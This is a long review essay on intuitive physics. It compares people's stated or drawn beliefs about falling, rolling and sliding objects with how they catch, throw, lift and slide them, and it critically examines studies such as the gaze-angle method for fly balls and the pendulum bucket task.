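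Krist (2003) had children launch an object with a slingshot, and their competence at throwing did not extend to it. Vicovaro lists the study among those that found no dissociation between action and cognition. The children's unfamiliarity with the elastic could explain only some kinds of failure. In an ideal slingshot, the speed of the shot is proportional to how far the person pulls back the band. For a level shot off a ledge, the pull should then follow the same D/√H rule as a push, so hitting a target at the same distance from a ledge four times as high should take half the pull. A child who knew the rule but misjudged the band's strength would get every shot wrong by the same proportion, but would still pull less for a higher ledge. If children fail to make even that adjustment, they are unlikely to have a general account of falling that they can apply with any tool.

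### Why some actions succeed and others fail

Feedback has the best evidence behind it. Hecht and Bertamini describe a 1996 experiment by Krist, Loskill and Schwarz in which children rode on a conveyor belt and tried to drop an object onto a target on the ground. At first they always let go right above the target, but they quickly learned when to release the object. Taken alone, the first drops would suggest a belief that objects fall straight down, while the later drops would suggest a belief close to Newtonian physics. But the children may have learned only to let go earlier on this belt at this speed.

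Practice over a much longer period can also improve a throw. Hecht and Bertamini recount a 1933 study by Stimpel, who had people throw an ivory sphere at a target on a table 5 m away. Wires under the cloth and beside the thrower's hand recorded the ball's landing point and flight time, which Stimpel used to calculate the launch angle. People's first throws were inefficient, but after several series of 317 throws their angles approached 45°, the angle that needs the least speed when the hand and the target are level. By contrast, children of various ages in a 1992 study by Krist judged that a ping-pong ball would go farther if launched at a shallower angle.

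Hecht and Bertamini take Stimpel's throwers to have acquired implicit knowledge of how launch angle relates to effort. A 5 m throw at 45° does take less effort than one at 20°, which needs a launch speed of about 8.7 m/s instead of 7.0 and 56% more energy. But throwers would also drift towards 45° if they cared only about hitting the target. Releasing the ball 3° too steeply makes a 45° throw land only 3 cm short, but makes a 20° throw land 60 cm too far. Someone who repeated throws that hit and abandoned those that missed could therefore arrive at 45° without knowing anything about energy. Stimpel's result shows that practice brings people to the efficient angle, but not whether they know how angle relates to effort.

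Practice with the specific action could also explain much of the wider pattern, though this is conjecture because no single experiment compares all the tasks. Children often push and throw balls and see where they go. Few people regularly try to hit a mark by dropping something as they walk past, and even fewer send pucks round bends. Many children are unfamiliar with slingshots. On this view, people succeed at what they have practised, and without practice they plan using the same beliefs they express in words. The view would be more convincing if researchers measured people's practice before testing them, because otherwise it is too easy to conclude that an action was unfamiliar because people failed at it.

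Another conjecture is that people allow for motion they have deliberately given an object, but overlook motion it picked up by being carried. Someone pushing a ball off a ledge has to think about its forward speed because they control it, whereas someone dropping an object while walking controls only when to let go. This conjecture fits the ledge and walking-drop results well, and is also consistent with the proposal by Shaffer and colleagues. It doesn't explain the slingshot or puck results, since in both cases the person deliberately sets the object moving.

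Children as young as 5 can do well at propelling an object, while many adults drop one in the wrong place, so age alone doesn't explain who succeeds. Age seems to matter within a task, partly because older children have revised the belief that a dropped object falls straight down and partly because they are better at carrying out what they planned.

A researcher could test these explanations by having the same people push a ball off a ledge, fire one from a slingshot and drop one while walking, each from several heights and without seeing where the ball lands. If accuracy depends on everyday practice, people who often drop or toss things while moving, such as people who deliver newspapers by bicycle, should do unusually well at the walking drop, even if they still draw the ball falling straight down.

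## Catching, hitting and lifting objects

People are often very good at catching falling objects even though their understanding of simple Newtonian motion is surprisingly poor. Zago and Lacquaniti (2005) describe this contrast in *Cognitive, perceptual and action-oriented representations of falling objects* and argue that understanding and catching may draw on different levels of representation. If catchers acted on the exaggerated belief that heavy objects fall much faster than light ones, they would reach too early for a heavy ball or too late for a light one.

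Catchers can adjust their hands while watching the ball, so a good catch doesn't by itself show that they predicted its motion. Researchers have tried to distinguish prediction from correction, often by hiding part of the motion.

### Punching a ball as it leaves a ramp

La Scaleia, Lacquaniti and Zago (2014), in *Neural Extrapolation of Motion for a Ball Rolling Down an Inclined Plane*, studied a motion that people judge badly. In earlier experiments with animations, observers thought an object sliding down a slope looked most natural if it sped up at first and then kept a constant speed, when it should go on accelerating. Rolling is harder still, because some of the energy goes into spin. A solid ball that rolls down a slope of angle α without slipping accelerates at

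a = (5/7) g sin α.

The ball in this experiment met a little rolling resistance and accelerated at 3.21, 4.71 and 5.90 m/s² on slopes of 30°, 45° and 60°. Once it left the ramp, it fell with the usual acceleration of 9.81 m/s².

Fifteen people tried to punch a soft, 9 cm wide ball just after it rolled off the ramp. Each made 180 attempts, and the ball's starting point varied unpredictably. They would punch too late if they assumed that the ball kept a constant speed, and too early if they ignored its spin. On the 30° ramp, for example, a roll that takes 0.6 seconds would take only about 0.49 seconds if the ball slid without friction. On average, people punched just 16 milliseconds late, with no significant difference between slopes, and they hit the ball in 88% of attempts.

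They could see the ball all the way down the ramp, however, and La Scaleia and colleagues think they used what they saw there to adjust their punches. They couldn't have used what they saw of the fall, which lasted 18 to 80 milliseconds, because the hand takes 100 to 300 milliseconds to respond to visual information. But even in 80 milliseconds, gravity moves the ball only about 3 cm from where it would otherwise have been, which is less than its radius, so a person who ignored gravity after the edge could still have hit it.

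In a second experiment, a rod stopped the ball 2 cm before the end of the ramp, and 15 people (seven of them from the first experiment) punched where they imagined the ball would be. Their average timing was about as accurate as before, at 13 milliseconds early, but they were 51 milliseconds early on the 30° ramp, 3 late on the 45° ramp and 15 late on the 60° ramp. La Scaleia and colleagues suggest that people assumed the unseen part of the motion always lasted about as long as it did at 45°. It lasts 38 milliseconds longer at 30° and 15 milliseconds less at 60°, so the errors roughly fit. The accurate average therefore seems to come from an assumption that was right for the middle slope. People also aimed about as accurately as they had with the real ball, but a screen showed them the point to hit, so they didn't have to work out where the ball would go.

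Twelve other people, none of whom had seen the ball fall off the ramp, traced its imagined path in the air with a hand. Over the first 12 cm, their median directions were 35°, 46° and 65° below the horizontal, close to the true 36°, 48° and 61°. But the ramp's slope provides most of the answer, since continuing its line would give 30°, 45° and 60°. The true path differs enough from that line to test people's understanding of the fall only with the 30° ramp, where they bent the path by about the right amount.

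Tracing a path is close to drawing one, and these people did it fairly well after watching a real ball. Poor displays may therefore explain some of the errors in earlier judgment studies. In *Rolling Motion Along an Incline*, Ceccarelli, La Scaleia and colleagues (2018) showed 15 people a ball rolling down a ramp in a life-size virtual laboratory and had them change the slope until the motion looked natural. They came fairly close to the slope that matched the ball's acceleration. They did better when the ramp started at the correct angle, which could be partly because they could accept the first slope they saw. But people were also generally accurate in another experiment in which the ramp never started at the correct angle. At least for rolling balls, people's judgments and actions differ less when both are based on a realistic scene.

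### Reaching a fly ball without predicting where it will land

A fielder seems to need to predict where a high ball will land, because they have to start running long before it comes down. *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins's suggestion that, in a catcher's mind, "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on". To calculate the landing point, the catcher would need the ball's launch speed and angle, its mass, the air friction and the strength of gravity.

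Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, describe a much simpler method, which uses only the direction in which the catcher is looking. Suppose that someone throws a ball from the height of the catcher's eyes, with horizontal speed u, and that it returns to that height after a time T. If we ignore air resistance, its height above eye level at time t is ½gt(T − t). If the catcher is standing exactly where the ball will arrive, its horizontal distance from them is u(T − t). The angle of gaze above the horizontal, α, then satisfies

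tan α = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt / 2u.

The time remaining cancels out, so the tangent of the angle rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives. The angle itself keeps rising too, but more and more slowly. It looks quite different to someone standing in the wrong place. For a ball thrown at 45° that covers 8 m before returning to eye level, the angle of gaze changes as follows:

| Share of the flight completed | Catcher 10 m away | Catcher 8 m away | Catcher 6 m away |
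|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11° | 14° | 21° |
| 50% | 18° | 27° | 45° |
| 75% | 21° | 37° | 90° (overhead) |
| 100% | 0° | 45° | behind them |

A fielder should run forward if their gaze begins to drop, because the ball will fall short, and run back if their gaze begins to rise faster and faster, because the ball will go over them. A fielder who adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze rising at a steadily decreasing rate will meet the ball, without knowing in advance where that will happen.

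Fielders on film behave as this method predicts. They tend to reach the right distance at the same moment as the ball, whereas someone who had worked out the landing point could run straight there and wait. Reed and colleagues also describe a neural network whose only input was the changing angle of gaze and whose only output was an acceleration forwards or backwards. After about 50 rounds of selection, it reached the ball on time by controlling the angle in the same way. This shows that the method is enough to reach the ball, though not that people use it. Reed and colleagues limit their claim to balls that come straight at the catcher, because researchers disagree about how people handle balls to the side.

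The method works for any constant value of g. A fielder who relied on it could catch a ball on the Moon, if they could run well enough there, so their success on Earth doesn't show how strong they expect gravity to be.

### What catchers say about their own gaze

Reed and colleagues then studied whether people know that they do this. They first asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would decide whether to move forward or back for a catch. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, but the student was working it out on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the others credited experience. The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, which can't be right, because fielders start running the correct way before the ball gets there.

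In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change while they watched various throws. The students did well on balls that fell short or flew overhead, but scored only 28% on a ball they would catch in front of their eyes. Most said their gaze would go up and then down, because the ball does. They were as confident in this answer as in their correct ones, and those who played at a high level were no more accurate.

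In a third experiment, nine people caught real balls while paying attention to their gaze. After each throw, they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. This procedure largely meets Newell and Shanks's requirements that people be asked promptly and with the right cues. A camera recorded how the angle of gaze actually changed. For the catch closest to eye level, only one person chose the correct description, "up at a decreasing rate". Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

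The six were not far off. In the 8 m example above, gaze rises by 14° in the first quarter of the flight and only 8° in the last. Reed and colleagues reply that people can detect such changes, since in earlier work catchers controlled the angle well even when looking up more steeply. But people may be able to control an angle without noticing how it changes, so this doesn't show that the six could have noticed the final rise. The two reports of a drop are harder to explain. A fielder who ran so that their gaze rose and then fell would miss every time, because the ball would land in front of them.

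These mistakes are about the catcher's own eyes, like the mistakes of Piaget's children about where they released the sling. All of the catchers presumably knew that a thrown ball goes up and comes down, but they misjudged how this would look to the person catching it. The study is good evidence that people can't report how they catch, but it provides little evidence of whether they hold false beliefs about the ball's flight.

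### Whether timing a catch takes a model of gravity

A catcher must run to the right place and also close the hand at the right moment. Many researchers think that the brain uses an internal model of gravity to time this. People are poor at seeing acceleration, and visual information takes time to affect their muscles, so they need some way to allow for how much a falling ball will speed up. In 2007, Baurès and colleagues argued that such a model is unnecessary because visual information guides the timing continuously until the catch. Defenders of the model replied that this ignores the delay between seeing and moving.

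The size of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose that the last useful glimpse of the ball comes τ seconds before it arrives, when it is falling at speed v. A catcher who assumes that it will keep that speed will expect it too late by

gτ² / 2v.

For a ball dropped from 2 m, that makes the catcher 9 milliseconds late if the delay is 0.1 seconds, 46 if it is 0.2, and 133 if it is 0.3. Baurès and colleagues could well be right that gravity is hardly worth modelling if the delay is 0.1 seconds, but the catcher would miss if it is 0.3.

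Catchers might also learn from experience to close their hands sooner, but the correction they need depends on the height of the drop. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it is 46 milliseconds for a 2 m drop and 80 milliseconds for a 1 m drop. La Scaleia and colleagues cite several studies in which people's movements stay timed to the ball's arrival over a range of heights, so one fixed correction would not be enough. A separate learned correction for every height would be hard to distinguish from a model of gravity.

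La Scaleia, Zago and Lacquaniti (2015), in *Hand interception of occluded motion in humans*, tested the two accounts by hiding the fall. A ball rolled down a ramp, accelerating at about a fifth of the gravitational rate, then fell off the end in a parabola. Participants always saw it on the ramp, but in some trials they couldn't see it fall. They hit it equally well either way. Their hands also met the parabola at different points in different trials, even at the first repetition. They couldn't have predicted the fall from the roll alone, because the ball's acceleration increased about fivefold at the edge. La Scaleia and colleagues conclude that people assumed the hidden ball would fall under gravity and air drag, and that they had learned this from earlier experience.

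People can't use continuous visual guidance to hit a ball they can't see, so these hits are good evidence that they can act on a prediction of how it will fall. It is less clear whether they also rely on prediction when the ball is in view. In the 2014 experiment with an imaginary ball, by contrast, people's punches scattered randomly around the target instead of along the path. People may predict better when there is a real ball to hit, although the ramps also differed between the two experiments.

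Simulations suggest that successful catches alone don't show whether a catcher accounts for gravity. In *Gravity Prior and Temporal Horizon Shape Interceptive Behavior under Active Inference*, Russo, Maselli and colleagues (2025) programmed four artificial catchers to slide a cursor along a line and meet a falling ball. Two accounted for gravity, and two assumed that the ball would keep its current velocity. All four generally got close, though the two that accounted for gravity were more accurate across a range of starting positions and speeds. In one sample run, however, a catcher that accounted for gravity failed to reach the ball, while its counterpart without gravity succeeded. The simulation probably understates how much ignoring gravity reduces accuracy, because it represented the delay in the nervous system only by making the catchers start late, and after that gave them noisy but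 up-to-date information.

Russo and colleagues describe the question as still open, but note wide support for the view that people combine prediction with correction along the way. That view seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. People also predict motion less well under altered gravity, which suggests that they have some expectation of normal gravity.

### Lifting objects that weigh the same but feel different

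In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier when someone lifts them. One old explanation is that people expect the larger object to be heavier and lift it too forcefully, so it rises more easily than they expect and feels light. If so, the illusion should fade once people learn how much force each object needs.

Flanagan and Beltzner tested this in 2000 by having people lift two such objects over 40 trials while sensors in the handles measured the force of their fingers. According to a summary by the Flanagan Lab, *distinct sensorimotor and perceptual weight memories*, people at first used too much force on the large object and too little on the small one, then learned to match their force to the true weight, but the small object still felt heavier. *Lifting without Seeing* (2010) similarly reports that people corrected their force after the first few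 lifts but the illusion didn't weaken. The Flanagan Lab concludes that the original finding rules out the old explanation and shows that the system controlling the fingers can work independently of perception.

Harris, Saccone and colleagues (2024), in *New evidence for the sensorimotor mismatch theory of weight perception*, dispute this. They point out that several other experiments found only partial adaptation or none, and that researchers have used at least 11 different measures of force, often without saying why they chose them. They had 34 people lift a 5 cm cube and an 8 cm cube, each weighing 300 g, and combined the four most common measures into one. People used more force on the large cube throughout, and the difference didn't shrink significantly over 62 lifts.

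Harris and colleagues also found that the cubes felt lighter when people applied more force to them, with a correlation of −0.18. But this calculation combined data from both cubes. The large cube received more force and felt lighter, so a correlation would appear even if force had no effect on how heavy either cube felt. When the researchers used two identical-looking cubes of different weights and analysed each cube separately, the pooled correlations were close to zero. The evidence that people keep applying the wrong force is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so causes the illusion.

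Whichever side is right, what people say about the weights disagrees with how they lift them. If Flanagan and Beltzner are right, people lift the objects as if they weighed the same while reporting that the small one is heavier. The disagreement is greater if Harris and colleagues are right, because people then prepare for the large object to be heavier while saying that the small one is.

People's expectations before lifting an object can also differ from how heavy it feels. In *Size Matters*, Buckingham and Goodale (2013) gave people metal and polystyrene cubes adjusted to weigh the same. People expected the metal cubes to be denser, but the illusion they felt did not follow that expectation. A researcher could therefore get three different estimates of an object's weight from a person's prediction, their lift and their report of how heavy it felt. Someone choosing the lighter of two boxes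 would presumably go by how heavy they felt.

### Skill without a matching belief

*Doing without believing* (Brownstein and Michaelson, 2016) examines the idea that a skilled catcher must believe the right things at some level, even if they can't put them into words. The idea is part of a philosophical debate about skill. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something means knowing, of some particular way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it. Knowing something normally requires believing it, so on this view a batter who can hit a ball should believe that the way they hit it is a way for them to do so.

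Baseball batters seem to be a counterexample. They track the ball for part of its flight, then their gaze jumps ahead to where they expect the ball to be. If asked, they would probably deny doing this. Coaches tell them to watch the ball all the way to the bat, and Brownstein and Michaelson presume that most batters think they do. Following it that far is usually impossible, because when a ball travelling at 60 miles per hour is 5.5 feet from the plate, a batter would have to turn their gaze at about 1,100° per second to keep up, and professionals manage about 150°.

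Brownstein and Michaelson also cite the catchers studied by Reed and colleagues as an example and say that fielders report feeling their gaze rise and fall. This is a little too strong. Most of the students who imagined an eye-level catch reported this, but only two of the nine people who had just made such a catch did.

An Intellectualist can reply that the batter has two beliefs, a conscious one about watching the ball and an unconscious one that guides their eyes. Some philosophers think that people's beliefs are divided into separate compartments, which operate in different situations and may contradict each other. Brownstein and Michaelson accept that this is possible, but object that the supposed unconscious belief doesn't respond to evidence as beliefs do. A person who picks up a milk carton and finds it nearly weightless stops believing that it is full. By contrast, when the softball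 pitcher Jennie Finch pitched to several of the best hitters in baseball, they kept missing, although every miss was evidence that their usual way of watching the ball didn't work. They needed practice, and new information wouldn't have helped.

This objection is good but not decisive. People also keep some ordinary beliefs despite contrary evidence, and practice might be a slow way of learning from evidence. The hitters would presumably have improved if they had faced Finch every day for a year. Whether what they learned would count as a belief may depend partly on how we define "belief".

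The case against a hidden belief about the ball's path is stronger for the fielder than for the batter. The batter has to anticipate where the ball will be, so something in their head must represent its future motion. A fielder who controls the angle of their gaze doesn't need such a representation. They may have true or false beliefs about how balls fly, but their running doesn't depend on them, so a successful catch may imply no belief about the trajectory. An observer could still work out what the fielder wants. If wind carries the ball off course and the fielder changes direction to meet it, they are trying to catch it, whatever path they would draw for the ball.

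## The same physical problem posed in different response formats

Catching a fly ball and drawing the path of a cannonball differ in many ways, so a disagreement between them could have many causes. Smith and colleagues removed most of those differences in their pendulum study by having the same students catch a ball, release it and draw its path. Studies of sliding pucks and tilted glasses have also varied how people respond but kept the physical problem the same.

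### One pendulum and three tasks

Smith and colleagues tested 35 undergraduates in the pendulum study and analysed data from 32, excluding three who often seemed to respond at random. On a computer screen, a ball swung up to 35° either side of the vertical, taking 2.5 seconds to go there and back. The researchers chose these values to make it look like a real pendulum about 6 m away, which works out to a cord about 1.55 m long.

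In the catching task, a picture of a knife showed where the cord would break, and students slid a bucket with the mouse to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket was fixed and students clicked to cut the cord. The bucket was 0.62, 1.09 or 1.55 m below the lowest point of the swing, on the same scale as the cord. Each bucket position in the releasing task was also the landing point in one of the catching trials, so students had to work out the landing point from the cut in the catching task and the cut from the landing point in the releasing task.

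A ball cut loose at the lowest point of the swing is moving sideways at about 2.3 m/s, so it lands 0.84 m to the side if the bucket is at the highest level and 1.32 m if the bucket is at the lowest.

Finally, students drew the ball's path on four diagrams like those Caramazza and colleagues had used in 1981. To compare the drawings with the catches, the researchers extended each drawn line and noted where it crossed the three bucket heights, giving 12 imaginary catches per student. Three assistants also sorted the drawings by shape.

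### A Newtonian model and four rivals

Someone who knows the physics perfectly can still put the bucket in the wrong place by misjudging the ball's distance or clicking too late. Smith and colleagues therefore compared students' answers with a model of a person who uses Newton's equations but is uncertain about the scene.

One uncertainty is how far away the pendulum is, which people can't tell from a flat screen. Someone who thinks it is 3 m away instead of 6 m will think everything on the screen is half as large, and should therefore expect a ball falling under Earth's gravity to gain speed on the screen at twice the rate. If the ball is cut loose at the lowest point, they would expect it to land about 29% closer to the middle. The model also includes random errors in placing the bucket, which grow with the length of the fall, and in timing the click.

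The four rival models kept these random errors but replaced Newton's equations with other rules:

| Model | Cut at the lowest point, moving right | Cut at the top of the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian | Curves down and to the right | Falls straight down |
| Angled | Moves in a straight line, at a slope fitted to the answers | Moves in a straight line, at a slope fitted to the answers |
| Outward | Falls straight down | Moves outward in a straight line, roughly continuing the cord |
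| Straight-down | Falls straight down | Falls straight down |
| Impetus | Follows the arc for a fixed distance, then drops | Goes a little beyond the top of the swing, then drops |

The three bucket heights help distinguish students who expect a curved path from those who expect a straight one. A student who expects a ball released from the lowest point to travel in a straight line at 40° to the vertical will place the lowest bucket almost exactly right, at a horizontal distance of 1.30 m. But they will place the highest bucket at 0.52 m, when the ball actually lands at 0.84 m.

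Smith and colleagues had to build the alternatives to the Newtonian model, mostly from patterns in people's drawings, because hardly anyone had written down a precise wrong theory of falling. When the Newtonian model fits best, it therefore shows only that people's answers were closer to its predictions than to straight lines or arcs that continue the earlier motion. Someone who imagined a slightly wrong curve might still be classified as Newtonian.

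### Accurate catches and inaccurate drawings

Averaged over students, the bucket positions correlated at 0.988 with the Newtonian model's predictions, and the landing points in the releasing task at 0.998. These figures are less impressive than they look, because anyone who knows roughly which way the ball will go will get a high correlation, and the responses also correlated very highly with the true answers (0.969 and 0.989).

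The students tended to put the bucket too near the centre when catching the ball, and often overshot the bucket when releasing the ball. The Newtonian model produced similar errors, with correlations of 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing. All four rival models fitted much worse, even after a penalty for the number of adjustable quantities. The angled model fitted best of the four, followed by the impetus model. The outward and straight-down models fitted far worse than those two, presumably because in both a fast-moving ball drops vertically from the lowest point.

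Smith, Battaglia and Vul had some freedom in choosing which uncertainties to include in their model. *Consistent Physics Underlying Ballistic Motion Prediction* describes a pilot with 57 people in which the display paused while people placed the bucket. The researchers attributed the errors in catching to the pause, which they thought made people underestimate the ball's speed. In the main study, they instead modelled uncertainty about the pendulum's distance. Either misjudgment can make someone expect the ball to land too close to the centre. The model's close match to people's errors shows that Newtonian physics plus a plausible misjudgment can produce those errors, but not which misjudgment people made.

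When students were considered individually, the Newtonian model also best fitted the catches and releases of 24 of the 32. The impetus model was best for five, the angled model for two and the outward model for one. Yet only seven students drew paths roughly consistent with Newtonian physics, and about 6% got all four right.

| | Drew roughly correct paths | Drew other paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Newtonian model fitted catches and releases best** | 5 | 19 |
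| **Another model fitted best** | 2 | 6 |

Five of the 24 Newtonian students (21%) drew roughly correct paths, as did two of the other eight (25%). In this sample, drawing a good path did not predict acting on good physics, but with only eight students in the second group, chance could easily hide a moderate relationship.

Smith and colleagues also report that nobody's drawings matched the non-physical model that best fitted their actions. This tells us little, because it concerns only the eight students whose actions best fitted a non-physical model. The assistants couldn't classify the drawings of five of them, two drew roughly correct paths, and one drew outward paths but acted in line with the angled model. The 15 students who drew incorrect paths (angled, outward or straight down) are much better evidence, because the Newtonian model best fitted the actions of 14 of them.

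A student's catches also said little about where their drawn paths would land. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.17 within each person. For comparison, the average of four catches of the same ball predicted a fifth catch at 0.52. (Both figures presumably concern errors, since the positions themselves would correlate much more strongly.)

But a low correlation between two tasks doesn't prove that people use different physics in them. The average errors in catching and releasing correlated at only 0.35, but the Newtonian model's errors correlated at only 0.19, even though it uses the same equations for both tasks. People make different errors when they place a bucket than when they time a click, and drawing could have its own sources of error.

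### Whether the still pictures or the order caused the errors

Students always drew last, after 480 catches and releases, so they may have been tired or bored. But they had also seen the ball's whole fall in a practice trial at the start of each interactive task, which, if anything, should have helped them draw the right curve. It may also have helped them in those tasks, where one look at a real path could be enough to rule out a straight line.

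The still pictures were a more serious problem. In the second experiment, Smith and colleagues had 67 other students draw the path on the screen with the mouse. About half of them first watched the pendulum swing. None had done any catching or releasing beforehand, and everyone had to continue the path almost to the edge of the screen.

Seeing the motion changed the drawings without making them more accurate. When the cord broke at the lowest point, 13 students in the still-picture group drew the ball falling straight down, compared with five in the motion group. Most of the motion group realised that the ball would keep moving sideways, but few of them drew the right curve. For the three cut points where the ball was moving, about 17% to 30% of each group drew the correct path, and the groups did not differ significantly.

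At the top of the swing, the motion group did worse. Only 6% drew the ball falling straight down, compared with 24% of the other group. Many who had watched the swing thought the ball would keep some sideways velocity, although it had stopped. Proffitt and Kaiser argued that animation helps people separate the swinging from the falling, but these students never saw the ball fall.

With about 33 people in each group, a moderate benefit of motion, such as a rise from 20% to 35% correct, would usually not reach statistical significance. But if the still pictures had caused most of the errors in the first experiment, the benefit should have been much larger. The results also make it unlikely that the earlier students drew badly mainly because they drew last.

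### Sliding a puck with a key or with an arm

The puck studies compare two ways of acting, without any drawing. In the first, by Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, people held down a key to propel a puck towards a target on a monitor. The longer they held it, the faster the puck left. If a constant force F pushes a puck of mass m for a time T, the puck leaves at speed FT/m. Friction then stops it after a distance d = v²/2μg, where μ describes how rough the surface is. To reach a target at distance d, a person must therefore hold the key for

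T = (m/F) × √(2μgd).

The researchers compared this rule with a simpler one in which press duration is proportional to distance, so a target four times as far away takes a press four times as long instead of twice as long.

Twenty students took part, and the analysis covered 16 of them. They first made 50 shots at targets 1 to 5 m away (in the simulation's scale) without seeing where the puck went. Their presses slightly favoured the proportional rule, with the data 1.88 times as probable under that rule as under the Newtonian one. They then took 200 shots with two pucks of different masses and watched the pucks slide. Their accuracy settled after about six shots, and the data from this stage were 9.71 times as probable under the Newtonian rule as under the proportional one.

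The next part tested whether people could use what they had learned only by watching. Students received a new puck and again couldn't see it slide. They treated its mass as about halfway between the masses of the two pucks they knew, and missed by 2.87 m on average. Then they watched a film of 24 collisions between the new puck and the old ones. The film showed which puck was heavier but not how the new puck slid. Afterwards, their average miss fell to 1.63 m. Neupärtl and colleagues reasonably conclude that people had worked out the puck's mass from the collisions and used it to adjust their presses.

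The evidence that people used a square root is weaker, because a square root is almost a straight line over distances from 1 to 5 m. For evenly spread targets, distance and its square root correlate at 0.995. Someone who pressed for a fixed minimum time plus the same amount for each extra metre could stay within 10% of the Newtonian press times. The study's results count against press times strictly proportional to distance, but the rule with a fixed minimum would have been very hard to tell from Newton's.

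In the virtual-reality experiment mentioned earlier, people who slid a real puck by hand followed the Newtonian rule even though they couldn't see where it went (Neupärtl, Rothkopf and Tatai, *Naturalistic embodied interactions elicit intuitive physical behaviour in accordance with Newtonian physics*, 2021). The real puck therefore seems to have let them use knowledge they already had, whereas people who pressed a key had to watch some shots first.

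The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers compared the new data with their earlier keyboard experiment, so they didn't randomly assign people to a key or a puck (Neupärtl, 2022, *Interacting with an uncertain physical world*). The earlier experiment also provided slight evidence for the proportional rule, at 1.88 to 1.

The proportional presses may not reflect a mistake about sliding. The researchers told people that a longer press would make the puck faster, but not that its speed would be proportional to the length of the press. Someone might have assumed that the key added energy to the puck at a steady rate, like a motor. Because the energy a puck needs is proportional to the distance it must slide, the length of the press should then be proportional to the distance too. This person would understand friction correctly but misunderstand how the key worked. By contrast, someone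 sliding a puck by hand has a lifetime of experience of how a push affects speed.

People can also use their knowledge of sliding to weigh risks, at least after practice. In *People use Newtonian physics in intuitive sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Tatai, Straub and Rothkopf, 2023), nine students slid a 250 g hockey puck across a table in virtual reality. They won a point if it stopped in a green zone 20 cm deep, and in most rounds they lost one, three or five points if it slid into a red zone behind the green one. Because the distance grows with the square of the speed, a push 5% too fast sends the puck about 5 cm past a target 0.5 m away, but about 18 cm past one 1.8 m away. A sensible player should therefore aim shorter at far targets when there is a red zone.

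The students did aim shorter at far targets, and a model that included the physics predicted their shots better than one that assumed the same spread at every distance. But they had made hundreds of practice slides with feedback, and may simply have noticed that long shots scatter more. Some also reacted to large losses differently from a player trying to win the most points, and the model fitted better once Tatai and colleagues let loss aversion vary between people. We therefore can't infer what a person expects the puck to do from where they aim unless we also know how much they mind overshooting.

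### Imagining an action

People may benefit from an action without touching anything. *Learning Through Simulation* (Aronowitz and Lombrozo, 2020) describes a problem that Schwartz and Black studied in 1999. Two glasses of the same height are filled with water to the same level, but one is wider. If you tip both at the same rate, does one spill first, and if so, which?

The wide one does. As a glass tilts, the water stays level, so it climbs one wall and falls away from the other. It reaches the rim when

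tan θ = (H − w) / r,

where θ is the angle of tilt, H is the height of the glass, w is the depth of the water and r is the radius of the glass. (This holds as long as the water still covers the whole bottom.) For two 10 cm glasses filled to 6 cm, a glass 8 cm wide spills at 45° and a glass 4 cm wide at 63°.

People often answer incorrectly when asked whether a narrow or a wide glass of the same height, filled to the same level, must be tilted further before the water reaches the rim. But when they imagine holding each glass and tilt their hand until the imaginary water reaches the rim, they tend to tilt the narrow glass further, which is correct. There is no real water to guide their movement, so they must be drawing on knowledge about pouring that they don't use when they answer in words.

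The tilting format is easier to get right by chance, however. Someone who chooses at random between "the wide one", "the narrow one" and "both together" is right a third of the time. Someone who tilts two imaginary glasses at random will tilt the narrow one further half the time, because the two angles will almost never be equal. A convincing result has to beat that chance rate, for example by showing that people's average tilts differ reliably in the right direction. A person may also believe that the glasses spill at almost the same angle, and so answer "both together" while tilting the narrow one slightly further.

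Imagining an object's motion can help even when the person doesn't imagine causing it. Vicovaro describes an experiment in which people judged how long a ball would take to reach the ground after rolling off a raised surface. As with the ball dropped by the walker, the time depends on the height and not on the horizontal speed. People who could picture the fall relied only on the height. Those who saw a static version also let the horizontal speed influence their answers, and their eye movements suggested that they weren't picturing the fall. Smith and colleagues also cite a finding by Frick and colleagues that people judge pendulums more accurately after imagining one swinging.

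These results make it less likely that using the hands gives people special access to correct physics. People can apparently draw on some of the same knowledge by picturing an event in enough detail. But this doesn't always work. Most of the students who had just watched a pendulum swing still drew the ball's fall wrong, though they could presumably have pictured it.

### Two kinds of knowledge or one noisy answer

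Smith and colleagues favour the view that people think about physics in two ways. They can simulate events mentally, which produces fairly exact predictions, or they can reason from rules and facts that they can put into words, such as "the ball is moving right, and gravity pulls it down". On this view, students used simulation to place the bucket and applied the rules to draw the path.

This view explains why most of the drawings were poor and the catches good. It also fits Caramazza and colleagues' finding that physics lessons reduce errors in drawings, since lessons are mostly verbal. But unless the view specifies when people use each method, it can explain any result after the fact.

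Researchers disagree about which kind of knowledge is accurate. In 2001, Kozhevnikov and Hegarty argued that people's fast, automatic expectations follow the impetus belief and that deliberate reasoning can correct them. Part of their evidence was that when two objects vanish while moving down a screen, people remember the larger one as having fallen further. Smith and colleagues reply that this may be a quirk of vision. They also point out that their students had a few seconds for each catch and release, so those answers weren't snap reactions, yet they were more accurate than the drawings.

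The main alternative explanation is that people have only one source of knowledge but lose much of that knowledge when they draw. To draw a path, a person has to read many points off an imagined fall and join them, whereas catching the object takes only one point. If the person reads only a few rough points off a parabola, the drawn path might well be a straight line.

We can estimate how much noise this would take. If the average of four catches has a correlation of 0.52 with a fifth, then about 38% of the variation in single catches is repeatable and the rest is random. For drawings based on the same predictions to have a correlation of only 0.17 with catches, just 4% of the variation in the drawings could come from those predictions, and the other 96% would have to be noise.

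Pure noise on that scale doesn't fit the other results. Measurements that are 96% noise can't correlate with anything at more than about 0.2, on average. But each student's drawing errors correlated at 0.29 with the average errors of the others, and at 0.50 among those who saw only still pictures in the second experiment. These numbers are rough, because each student made only four drawings and the correlations varied enormously from person to person, but they suggest that people share some wrong ideas or habits when they draw.

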